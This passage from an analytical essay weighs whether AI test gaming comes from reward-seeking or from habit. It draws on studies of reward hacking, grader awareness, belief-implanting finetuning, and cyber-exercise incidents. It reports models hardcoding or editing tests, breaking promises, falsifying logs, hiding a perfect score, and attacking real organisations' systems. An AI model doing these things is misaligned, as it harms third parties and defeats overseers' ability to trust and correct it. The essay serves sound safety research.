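The pressure may be weak, though, because the agent may never be as confident during training that it is in deployment as it will be once deployed. Suppose its credence in being scored never drops below 0.6 during training. With the numbers above, both kinds of agent then game every such task and earn the same reward. In deployment, their credence might fall to 0.05 and they would behave differently, but training never exposed them to situations where their credence was that low.

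Suppose that credence dips to 0.2 in 2% of training episodes. The non-conditioning agent works honestly in those episodes and loses an expected 0.33 of reward each time. Its average disadvantage over all episodes is 0.0066, a fiftieth of the advantage that gaming has over honest work. This could still add up over a long training run, and it would grow if developers made training environments look more like real use, since the agent would then make the mistake more often.

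Training could also recover the lost reward by teaching the agent to suspect that realistic tasks are tests, which would raise c, or by weakening its preference for honest work, which would lower w. An agent with an inflated c would behave like a conditioning agent most of the time, but good enough evidence could still persuade it that nobody was scoring, whereas the same evidence would not affect a true conditioning agent.

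### Later rewards and distant ones

An agent in deployment would sometimes be right to expect a score. Cursor retrains its coding agent on users' reactions, so an ordinary session can be used for training a few hours later. Redwood Research thinks developers will quite plausibly do whatever it takes to make reward-seekers behave reasonably in deployment, which could include training them there.

If a developer trains on one session in twenty and the agent knows it, c is 0.05. A non-conditioning agent with w = 0.1 would then work honestly on the example task, while a conditioning agent would act as if every session will be trained on. But the later reward may also favour different behaviour. A user who tries "3h10m" will discover the hardcoding, and if users catch it 70% of the time, gaming is worth 0.27 and honest work 0.3. Both kinds of agent should then repair the bug. *The behavioral selection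 model for predicting AI motivations* makes roughly this point when it describes fitness-seekers as in a certain sense "more controllable", because they seem somewhat likely to keep following whatever selection pressures apply locally.

Redwood Research warns that someone other than the developer, human or AI, could promise an agent reward later in exchange for help now. The promise would be credible if the outsider seemed able to take control of the training system, because handing out reward takes almost no resources. Even without any communication from the outsider, an agent could reason that whoever ends up in power will probably retroactively reward the actions that helped, and start serving that party's interests. The agent might also come to believe it is already in a simulation run by such a party. Redwood Research considers this kind of distant influence plausible but quite uncertain.

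In the toy model, a promised reward of size R that the agent believes with probability 1% is worth 0.01R. To outweigh a w of 0.1, R has to be more than 10, which is ten times the reward for a successful task. It isn't clear that an agent trained on scores between 0 and 1 would value a score of 10 ten times as much as a score of 1. If it treats anything above 1 as no better than 1, a promise this doubtful won't change its behavior. Many reward-seekers might also ignore the distant future, since their rewards in training depended on more immediate consequences.

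Developers could make such promises harder to keep. For instance, when one AI system monitors another, they could delete the records of the monitor's sessions so that nobody can train on them later. Redwood Research also describes training copies of an agent in situations that look identical, but with reward functions designed by different people, and deploying only the copy trained on the developer's rewards. The hope is that this copy would respond only to the developer's incentives.

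### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes cases that look at first like conditioning. Four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. None of the prompts listed which systems the model was allowed to interact with.

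Anthropic had covered three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It thought then that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. It now says it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion.

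Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the environment as a simulation. To find out why the model acted this way, Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript and replayed it from points shortly before the harmful actions. When the replay began as the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, close to the share before the change.

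A line stating explicitly that the host was live on the public internet worked far better. The model then abandoned its original route in every replay, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

An unreleased research model took more care, spending a long time testing whether the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica and broke into several unrelated systems. It stopped when it eventually recognised a real company. This may have been luck, because in replays from the same point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. That rate fell to zero when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and rose to 100% when Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the situation was real.

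Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and acted on the assumption that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, it accessed the company's systems 69% of the time. More proof that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%), but a notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

### Conditioning, habit or reasonable trust

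Mythos 5 treated nearly everything it saw as part of the exercise. This resembles a conditioning reward-seeker, which acts as if it were in training regardless of the evidence, but such an agent assumes that a grader is scoring it, not that its surroundings are fake. These models really were in an evaluation with a definite way to succeed, so their credence in being scored should have been high. Proof that a server is real doesn't lower c. If it changes anything in the toy model, it raises w, because an agent that cares about strangers now has a stronger reason to hold back. A non-conditioning reward-seeker that cared little about strangers would have carried on, as a conditioning one would.

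The effect of the blunt statement doesn't show which kind of agent this is either. An agent with some concern for real victims might go ahead when it thinks there is a 30% chance that they exist and stop when it is nearly certain that they do. A reward-seeker with no such concern might stop because the statement made the exercise look like a test of restraint.

There is better evidence for something like habit. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed it. An agent that had only learned a fact about the rules should respond about equally in the two cases. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. However, the transcript in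 the delayed version shows the model continuing past the reminder, and the model may have inferred from this that it had already considered the reminder and decided it didn't apply.

A fixed response to a cue can't be the whole explanation, though. When Anthropic showed the research model only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, the model left them alone in every replay and then searched for other targets that might be simulated. It was flexibly pursuing a goal, which could be either the hidden information or the score for finding it. We can't tell which from this exercise, because finding the information achieves both.

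In another replay, Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model quit every time within four turns of losing its original target. The promise of no penalty would matter to a reward-seeker, but a model that only wanted a legitimate way out would also have quit. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping.

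The models had some good reasons to believe they were in a simulation. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, and evaluations do contain elaborate fakes. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it has no internet access, then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should then put the probability that the internet is real at about 9%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise that to about 50%. But a good replica would get many details right together, so the signs aren't independent.

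This makes one of Anthropic's comparisons less damning. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, classified 79% of them as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's own output clearly identified the system as real for only about 1% of its actions. But the copies saw each output without the earlier context, which included the statement that there was no internet access. We should expect part of the gap from a model that treated its instructions as accurate.

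Trust poorly explains how Mythos 5 answered questions. When it admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, against 13%). That modest difference depends on the audience, as the reward-seeker account would predict, but a learned habit of reassuring people could also produce it.

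Results from newer models give a little more support to the idea that beliefs about realism matter. In simulated versions of the exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. It is still hard to tell whether that belief led to the action or gave the model an excuse for it.

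Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and found no definite cause. Its classifier flagged milder versions in roughly 2 to 3% of training episodes, and in 42% of those the model's excuse was that the tests wouldn't check something. The model much more rarely acted badly while reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of episodes, mostly in computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The overall rate of biased reasoning didn't rise during training. These results show no sign of strong selection for conditioning, although an agent could act as if it were being scored without writing anything the classifier would flag.

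The incidents look most like stubborn pursuit of an assigned task. The models had good reason to expect a simulation, and Mythos 5 kept believing it was in one well after the evidence suggested otherwise. A test for conditioning would need to keep the targets plainly fictional and change only whether the model believes that anyone will score the run. A conditioning reward-seeker would behave the same either way, while a non-conditioning one should start working honestly once it thought scoring was unlikely enough.

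## Experiments on whether agents follow their beliefs about the grader

Anthropic's replays changed what the models believed about their surroundings. To tell a learned heuristic from reward-seeking, an experimenter has to change what a model believes its grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with several models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour shifts when its beliefs about the grader change, and the heuristic account predicts that it will shift little.

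### Changing a belief without stating it

The easiest way to change a belief is to write it in the prompt, for example that the grader prefers single quotation marks and the user prefers double ones. The researchers tried this but abandoned it as a measurement. When the user's message stated the conflict, GPT-5.5, a released OpenAI model, leaned towards the grader's style by 19 percentage points in one comparison and 40 in another. After the researchers added one line hinting at a subtle bug, both figures turned slightly negative (−9 and −5). Some of the model's reasoning included speculation about whether the stated preference was a trap.

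They turned instead to synthetic document finetuning, which changes the model's weights rather than its prompt. The researchers describe an imaginary world in which some claim is true. A language model extracts facts from the description and expands them into thousands of news articles, memos, papers and forum threads. The model under study then trains on these documents as it would on ordinary pretraining text. Each belief takes about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens, or word fragments. In one document, the script of an invented screencast, an engineer tells colleagues that OpenAI's graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The documents describe only what somebody prefers and never show an AI model acting on that preference, because the model under study might copy the behavior.

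Most of the beliefs concern three matters of style: list comprehensions or explicit for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors gracefully or stop immediately. None has a correct answer, so a model has little reason to switch except to please someone. The experiment therefore tests for the motive in the reward-seeker account. It doesn't measure test gaming itself, because these style choices have nothing to do with hardcoding test answers.

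### Why the experiment needs two copies

A model that starts writing comprehensions after learning that graders reward them may be seeking a high score, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. A similar inference occurred in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that an invented EU regulation favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

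The researchers therefore give each copy of a model two opposed beliefs. One copy learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want for-loops, and the other learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference between them:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

A small calculation shows why both copies are necessary. Suppose a model follows the grader on a share g of tasks and users on a share u, and otherwise writes comprehensions at its usual rate b. The first copy writes them at a rate of g + (1 − g − u)b and the second at u + (1 − g − u)b. The gap between the two rates is g − u, because the usual rate cancels out. With g = 0.5, u = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the copies write comprehensions 74% and 34% of the time, a gap of 40 points. A researcher with only the first copy could not tell how much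 of the 74% came from the grader.

The gap is zero both when a model ignores everyone and when it follows the grader and users equally often. Both g and u will also be low if the model rarely thinks of the documents while it works.

For most comparisons the researchers use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of raw rates, because a ceiling on raw rates can hide a real effect. A model that already writes comprehensions 95% of the time, for example, can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

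### Models with a known motive

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, every version favoured the party it was trained to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions. The user-pleasing version was less convincing, since it slightly favoured the grader on three other sets of tasks.

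Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the method, because that version had learned its role least well and the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. Training did move the model towards users, so their explanation is plausible, but a method biased towards graders would give the same result. A change in one model's gap during training is safer evidence than the size of any single gap, since both measurements use the same documents.

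A harder test came from Redwood Research, which had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On comprehensions, averaged over three rival authorities, the grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

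The documents never mentioned editing tests, and the cheating did not involve list comprehensions. A habit triggered by failing tests would not explain why a model starts to follow a grader's preference about how to build lists. For gpt-oss-120b, this result is the study's best evidence against a purely heuristic account.

The Kimi result is closer to what the heuristic account predicts. On a task with one impossible test, the cheating version still edited the test file in 13% of attempts after the document training, while the original never did. But the cheating version responded only weakly to the graders' supposed preferences. Redwood's impression was that Kimi had absorbed its training less thoroughly than the other model. The documents were also about OpenAI's graders, and Kimi, which comes from another company, may have no reason to regard those graders as its own.

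After training the gpt-oss cheater on a single belief, the researchers asked it in plain chat which style users preferred. In 23 of 96 cases it gave no usable answer because it tried to consult a code repository, the web or some other source that didn't exist. This looks like a habit carried over from coding tasks, even though the model otherwise follows the grader closely.

### The o3 training run

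The main subject was OpenAI's o3. The researchers took four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the invented EU law. For each checkpoint, the researchers finetuned 36 copies, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions of belief. They ran these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

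Averaged over all the tasks, the gap between the grader and each of its three rivals grew in the grader's favour from the early checkpoint to the late one. The researchers estimated a probability of practically 100% that each increase was real. Pairs without the grader, such as users against EU law, changed comparatively little, so the late checkpoint had not just become more likely to follow whatever it had read.

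The effect was weaker than average on Agentic Coding, where the model works through programming exercises with tools. The probability of growth there was only 60% to 81%, depending on the rival, while growth was clear on short Python problems. Agentic Coding is arguably the closest of the 14 sets to ordinary work by a coding agent. The researchers don't know why the effect is weaker there. The tasks may elicit less reward-seeking, or the model may recall the documents less often.

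Differences in recall might also explain part of the overall trend. All four checkpoints could answer direct questions about the documents, but the late checkpoint mentioned them more often while working. On ten of the task sets, it mentioned them in about 11% of its longest stretches of reasoning, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint. When the researchers counted only attempts that recalled the documents correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on each of those ten sets, so the comparison uses very little data.

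When the models did mention a preference, it was nearly always the grader's. A reward-seeker would do that, but so might any model that associates code more with graders than with users. To separate these explanations, the researchers suggest a test in which the grader's preference conflicts with Python's official style guide, but they have not yet run it.

The prompt-based version of the experiment didn't reproduce the trend either. In most settings, stating the grader's preference in the prompt changed the early checkpoint's behavior at least as much as the late one's. Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint was more likely to reason about the test itself, and it was also worse at following instructions in general. Both are reasonable explanations, but the researchers expected reward-seeking to rise with training and trusted the method whose results matched that expectation.

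### Promises kept for the grader

The researchers then ran the experiment with honesty instead of style. They taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. In an evaluation called Broken Promises Coding, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and a supervisor grants them only if the model promises never to use that tool. The model can then finish the task only by breaking its promise.

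| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader wants completion | Breaks promise if grader wants honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The grader's supposed preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one.

Before any document training, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate close to 87%, so learning that the grader wanted completion changed little. The model may have already assumed this, or it may have had a strong habit of finishing tasks. The drop to 9% when it learned that graders reward honesty is more informative, because a model driven only by a habit of finishing should not have become so honest. With that belief, the late checkpoint kept its word more often than the early one did under either belief.

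In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership would regard a broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it gave up. It made the promise and used the tool anyway.

The documents described situations much like this one, in which a constraint blocks a task, so the model may have learned something close to an instruction. But each copy had learned two conflicting preferences, and learning an instruction wouldn't explain why the late checkpoint sided so strongly with the grader. In Log Falsification, where the model faces a penalty unless it falsifies readings in a report to a regulator, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

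### Odd and even numbers

A simpler experiment needs no finetuning. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes many variations on this set-up. The late checkpoint generally followed the hint when the metadata field was named "reward", and as training went on, checkpoints increasingly followed it when the name was "score" or "grade". They didn't follow it when the name was "cost" or "loss", so the model was responding to what the number meant and not just to the presence of a hint. When the hint was written in brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.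 Few habits from ordinary coding tasks would produce this behavior, so it looks like flexible pursuit of a score.

Threats had less effect than one might expect. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the experimenters had told it that this would be misaligned and unwanted, or when the prompt gave a very high chance of an audit. When the prompt promised that a human would read the checkpoint's reasoning, it sometimes concluded that this was a bluff.

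The toy model of test gaming suggests that such persistence doesn't favour habit over reward-seeking. If the grader rewards only the wrong number, then h = 0 because the right number earns nothing. Gaming is then worth (1 − d)e, which is above zero unless detection is certain. A reward-seeker that expects to score zero at worst therefore has no reason to stop gaming.

These tests still rely on prompts, so they share the weakness seen with GPT-5.5. A model might also treat the hint as part of a puzzle and conclude that the user wants it to follow the hint. The released version of o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint did, so later training reduced the behaviour or at least hid it.

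### Reasoning about graders

Reasoning about graders also increased over the same o3 run. OpenAI examined this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Metagaming means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside a scenario's story, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code. The term covers both correct and mistaken reasoning, whether in training, an evaluation or real use.

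Metagaming rose on tests of alignment and on hard engineering tasks. In Log Falsification it rose while the length of the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in training throughout this period, so reasoning about graders can evidently spread without much successful cheating to reinforce it. This is what one would expect if such reasoning also helps with honest work.

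But a model can think about its grader without obeying it. In one evaluation, the model fills in a private survey and then gives a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. As training went on, the model reasoned more about oversight and reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it had started. OpenAI found the reasoning hard to interpret even when there was plenty of it. The model switched between saying it was in training and saying it was in an evaluation, and it used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it.

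Safety training had uneven effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in Log Falsification fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where high scores would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The large drop in Log Falsification may have occurred because the model acquired better reasons for being honest, or because it stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

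In real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. In the confirmed cases, the model never showed that it knew it was in deployment. This fits a conditioning reward-seeker. But written reasoning about graders is far too rare to explain much of the test gaming in ordinary use, though unwritten reasoning might explain more.

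### Signs of grader awareness inside the model

Some evidence about reasoning that models don't write down comes from system cards, the reports developers publish alongside new models. For its Claude Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic examined the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

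Anthropic found that this awareness in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was concentrated in coding environments with easily exploited graders. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed the card, reports it in about 24% of training episodes in those environments. The model was actively exploiting the grader in 6%, and awareness fell to around 3% in real deployment. The model's internal representations of exploitable and less exploitable environments also grew more distinct over training.

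Anthropic tested for a causal effect by steering Fable 5, adjusting its activations directly as it worked. When the researchers suppressed grader awareness, the model earned less reward and showed fewer of the habits that graders encourage, mostly in style and presentation. They saw no dramatic rise in bad behaviour. Grader awareness therefore seems to influence how Fable 5 presents its work more than whether the work is honest.

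Another of Anthropic's results fits the heuristic account better. Making training environments look more like real use changed some of the same coding habits considerably, while grader awareness fell only modestly. Something other than grader awareness must have sustained part of those habits, and an obvious candidate is that the context triggered them.

Awareness of a grader can also lead a model to conceal what it has done. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and submitted something worse, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite, and METR recorded a higher cheating rate for Sol than for any public model it had previously tested in that type of set-up. Both models aimed these actions at a grader, and a fixed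 habit of special-casing failing tests would not explain them. But neither case shows how the model would act if it believed that the grader rewarded something else.

Later system cards don't show a simple upward trend in danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, but this finding is too broad to establish whether models have become more or less aware of graders.

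### Objections to the measurements

The most obvious objection to the o3 results is that nobody uses those checkpoints, which had received no safety training. Their rise in grader-following also comes from a single training run. But the original gpt-oss-120b, which has been released, had a 33-point gap before Redwood taught it to cheat. Højmark and colleagues also argue that safety training may only teach a reward-seeker what graders want in particular situations. The released o3's mixed record on metagaming gives this some support, but a contrastive test of o3 before and after safety training would be much better evidence.

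Another objection is that the beliefs were artificial, and training on 20 million tokens of fiction might change a model in ways unrelated to its beliefs. The researchers did not broadly compare the finetuned models with the originals on unrelated tasks. They searched about 80,000 samples for signs that a model doubted the documents and found one. They also repeated one finetuning run five times with overlapping selections of documents, and the final rates all fell between 82% and 86%, so gaps of 50 points or more are unlikely to be noise. The researchers are less confident about future models, which may notice that a belief was implanted and hide their response to it.

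The gap also doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward from one that uses it to get something else. Højmark and colleagues deliberately exclude this distinction from their definition, because both kinds of model follow the grader while overseen. In the discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one side argues that a coherent schemer would not take such an obvious reward, since that would expose its misalignment. The other replies that the late o3 checkpoint had never been under much pressure to look aligned, and that developers seldom respond to a small hack with drastic retraining, so a schemer would lose little by being exposed. The reply seems right for this model, so its ultimate aim remains unknown. nostalgebraist disputes how these researchers interpret models' apparent interest in graders.

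### What a large or small gap would forecast

A grader gap is most useful alongside the rate at which the same model games tests.

| | Large grader gap | Small grader gap |
|---|---|---|
| Games tests often | Gaming should fall if the model comes to believe that graders catch it | Gaming should continue at much the same rate until training changes the habit |
| Rarely games tests | Good behaviour may depend on the belief that graders reward it | The model may share the developer's aims, or the documents may not have influenced it |

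For the duration converter, a developer could implant the belief that graders run hundreds of random durations instead of stating it in the prompt. An agent with a large gap should then fix the bug, while one with a small gap should keep hardcoding. Højmark and colleagues tested style and honesty but not hardcoding, so this forecast assumes that a model's gap carries over from one kind of choice to another. It seems to carry over within style, since models that favoured the grader on quotation marks usually did so on comprehensions too.

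A large gap in a well-behaved model would be a warning that its behaviour could change as soon as its beliefs about monitoring did. A small gap offers limited reassurance. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they acknowledge that a null result on a new model could just mean a poor set-up. Redwood Research adds that pure reward-seekers are probably easy to notice at first, while other fitness-seekers may not be. An influence-seeker, for instance, might ignore a grader whose score didn't affect which model the developer deployed, and so have a small gap in tests meant to detect it.

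## Predictions for longer tasks

Repairing the duration converter takes an agent a few minutes. Building the scheduling system around it could take hundreds or thousands of steps, each a single command or edit. Both accounts predict more test gaming on the longer job, but for different reasons, so a remedy that works if one account is correct may have no effect if the other is.

### Accumulation and threshold

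On the heuristic account, every step carries its own small chance that a cue appears and the habit fires. If that chance is q and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one lapse in n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.02, the chance of at least one lapse is 33% at 20 steps, just over 60% at 46 and 87% at 100. The chance rises with the number of steps even if the agent has no plan to lapse and doesn't know how long the task is.

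A reward-seeker compares gaming with honest work. Suppose each honest step succeeds 99% of the time and one uncorrected error ruins the task, so that h = 0.99ⁿ. If gaming passes the visible checks with probability e = 0.9 and gets caught with probability d = 0.3, it is worth 0.63. Gaming becomes the better option when

n > ln 0.63 / ln 0.99 ≈ 46

A pure reward-seeker would then do tasks of up to 45 steps honestly and game longer ones. (All these numbers are invented.) If the agent's success rate improved to 99.9% per step, it would start gaming at about 462 steps instead. A habit triggered by failing tests would also appear less often in a more skilled agent, so improvements in skill don't distinguish the two accounts very well.

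A longer task also allows strategies that take many steps. Suppose gaming first needs 30 steps of preparation, each 99% reliable, such as writing a program that works out the expected outputs for every function in the scheduling system. The switch to gaming then comes at about 76 steps instead of 46, because the preparation is worthwhile only on a longer task. A habit could produce any one of those 30 steps, but it gives the agent no reason to do them in order. A long exploit whose early steps are useless except as preparation is decent evidence of pursuit.

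The sharp switch would disappear in real data because tasks vary in how much reliability per step they allow. Suppose a third allow 98%, a third 99% and a third 99.5%.

| Steps in the task | Habit: chance of at least one lapse | Pure reward-seeker: share of tasks gamed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 0% |
| 23 | 37% | 33% |
| 46 | 61% | 67% |
| 93 | 85% | 100% |

From 23 steps onwards, a researcher with a few dozen runs at each length could hardly tell these columns apart, so plotting gaming against task length is a poor test. A better test would cut a 100-step job into five 20-step jobs and score each one separately. The habit would still produce at least one lapse across the five jobs 87% of the time. The reward-seeker would stop gaming, because honest work on each job would succeed 82% of the time, which is above 0.63.

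### How long the agent thinks the episode is

Splitting a task into pieces affects a reward-seeker only if it believes the pieces are scored separately. In its calculation, n is the number of steps it thinks share a reward. Redwood Research notes that work from many different transcripts could jointly determine one reward, so the agent can't work out n from the length of its conversation alone.

Suppose the scheduling system has 300 functions and each takes five steps. An agent that expects a separate score for each function sees a 95% chance of succeeding honestly, so it writes the function properly. An agent that expects one all-or-nothing score for the whole system sees about a 3 in 10 million chance of completing all 1,500 steps without an error, so it would start looking for a way to game the score on the first day. The agents could differ in this way even if their code, tests and instructions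 were identical.

An agent's belief about where an episode ends presumably comes from training, and ordinary deployment may do little to correct it. An agent rewarded after every small task might treat a week of work as a long series of small tasks. One trained on whole projects might treat the week as a single episode. Redwood Research considers the length of the perceived episode a key question for the risk from reward-seekers, because an agent that regards its entire deployment as one episode has time to carry out elaborate strategies, including, in the extreme case, taking over.

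The heuristic account predicts that an agent's beliefs about when scoring happens won't affect its behavior. A developer could test this by keeping the work fixed and changing only those beliefs, perhaps with the document training that Højmark and colleagues used. Nobody seems to have tried it.

### Agents that care about one action at a time

Training may also produce a return-on-the-action seeker, which wants only a high return on its current action and doesn't value the episode as a whole. That return, Gₜ, is the discounted sum of rewards from the current step on, so the agent can still look ahead. If the only reward comes at the end and isn't discounted, this agent starts gaming at 46 steps like any other reward-seeker.

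The difference appears when rewards arrive during the episode and later ones count for less. Suppose preparing a shortcut reduces reward by 0.2 now and adds 1 twenty steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the later reward adds only 0.12 to the return on the present action, which is less than the 0.2 lost, so the agent doesn't prepare the shortcut. An agent that values all reward in the episode equally would prepare it.

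A plan also needs later actions to carry it out. At step 40, a return-on-the-action seeker will finish what it began at step 2 only if finishing raises the return on step 40. If an overseer scores each action by its own standard, finishing often won't raise that return. Redwood Research calls such an action "perfectly selfish" and thinks this might make the agent safer, since an agent can do much less with one action than with a whole episode. But Redwood takes little assurance from this, because the arguments that actions would fail to cooperate are fragile.

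Developers could try to create such agents deliberately by adding an approval score to each action during training, then setting that score to zero for real work. They could also create them by accident, because many training programs cap how strongly any single action can be reinforced, which makes the incentives for different actions slightly inconsistent. Redwood Research finds the motive less plausible if an action is a single token. For coding agents that get one score when the tests run, the distinction does not change the forecast for longer tasks.

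### More steps or harder steps

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on chains of up to seven dependent tasks. In one chain, the agent finds an abnormal period in a server log, extracts the records from that period and matches them to other files. The models rarely gamed chains of one or two tasks and gamed somewhat more up to length four. The rate then jumped to an average of 8.1% at length five and levelled off. If each added task had carried the same chance of gaming, the rate would have risen from 8.1% at length five to about 11% at length seven.

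Thaman's explanation is that the fifth task is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. A reward-seeker might game that task because it is less sure that honest work will pass. A habit of inventing plausible output whenever checking is impossible would produce the same jump, so the result counts against constant accumulation more than against habits. The evidence is also thin, because each model attempted only five chains of each length, so 8.1% amounts to about five chains across all the models.

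Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available but more honest work to do. The median successful honest run went from 12 tool calls to 23, and all 13 models gamed more. Thaman reads this as a complexity threshold, beyond which a shortcut becomes simpler than honest work. But accumulation predicts a good deal of the increase. If a model has a fixed chance of gaming at each call, its rate on the hard version follows from its rate on the standard one:

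| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Hard tasks, if lapses accumulate per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Accumulation is enough to explain the increase in gaming among the models that game most, without a threshold. Among the models that rarely game, the rate rises by more than accumulation predicts, which looks more like a threshold, though an increase as small as Claude Sonnet 4.5's isn't statistically significant on its own. The comparison is rough because it applies the same pair of medians to every model.

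The ideal test would be a task that gets harder without getting longer. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) come close in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They planted two ways to cheat in simple text games: a file containing the answer and a bug in the game's code. They then varied the difficulty, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. Accumulation predicts less cheating in the shorter game, since there are fewer turns on which to lapse. Instead, cheating rose with difficulty in most models and games. The agents could search the files without using up a guess, so opportunities to cheat didn't fall as far as the number of guesses, but there is no obvious reason they would have increased.

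The researchers also made cheating progressively harder, from telling the agent where the answer file was to encrypting the file and hiding it among decoys, and cheating fell steadily. A reward-seeker should cheat less when e drops, but any agent would also cheat less if it couldn't find the file. Raising the stakes had little effect, which fits the reward-seeker account less well. The Claude and Gemini models cheated less when the prompt threatened to replace them if they lost than when it only asked them to win.

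### Lapses that come in clusters

The accumulation formula assumes that one lapse doesn't affect the next, which is clearly wrong for some agents. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. The models often played several games before first cheating, then cheated in nearly every game after that.

This makes gaming on long tasks worse than the formula suggests. With q = 0.02 and independent steps, an agent games an average of two steps in a 100-step task. If gaming one step makes the agent game every later step, the average rises to about 57. The chance of gaming at least one step is 87% in both cases, so a benchmark that records only whether a run contained any gaming would not show the difference.

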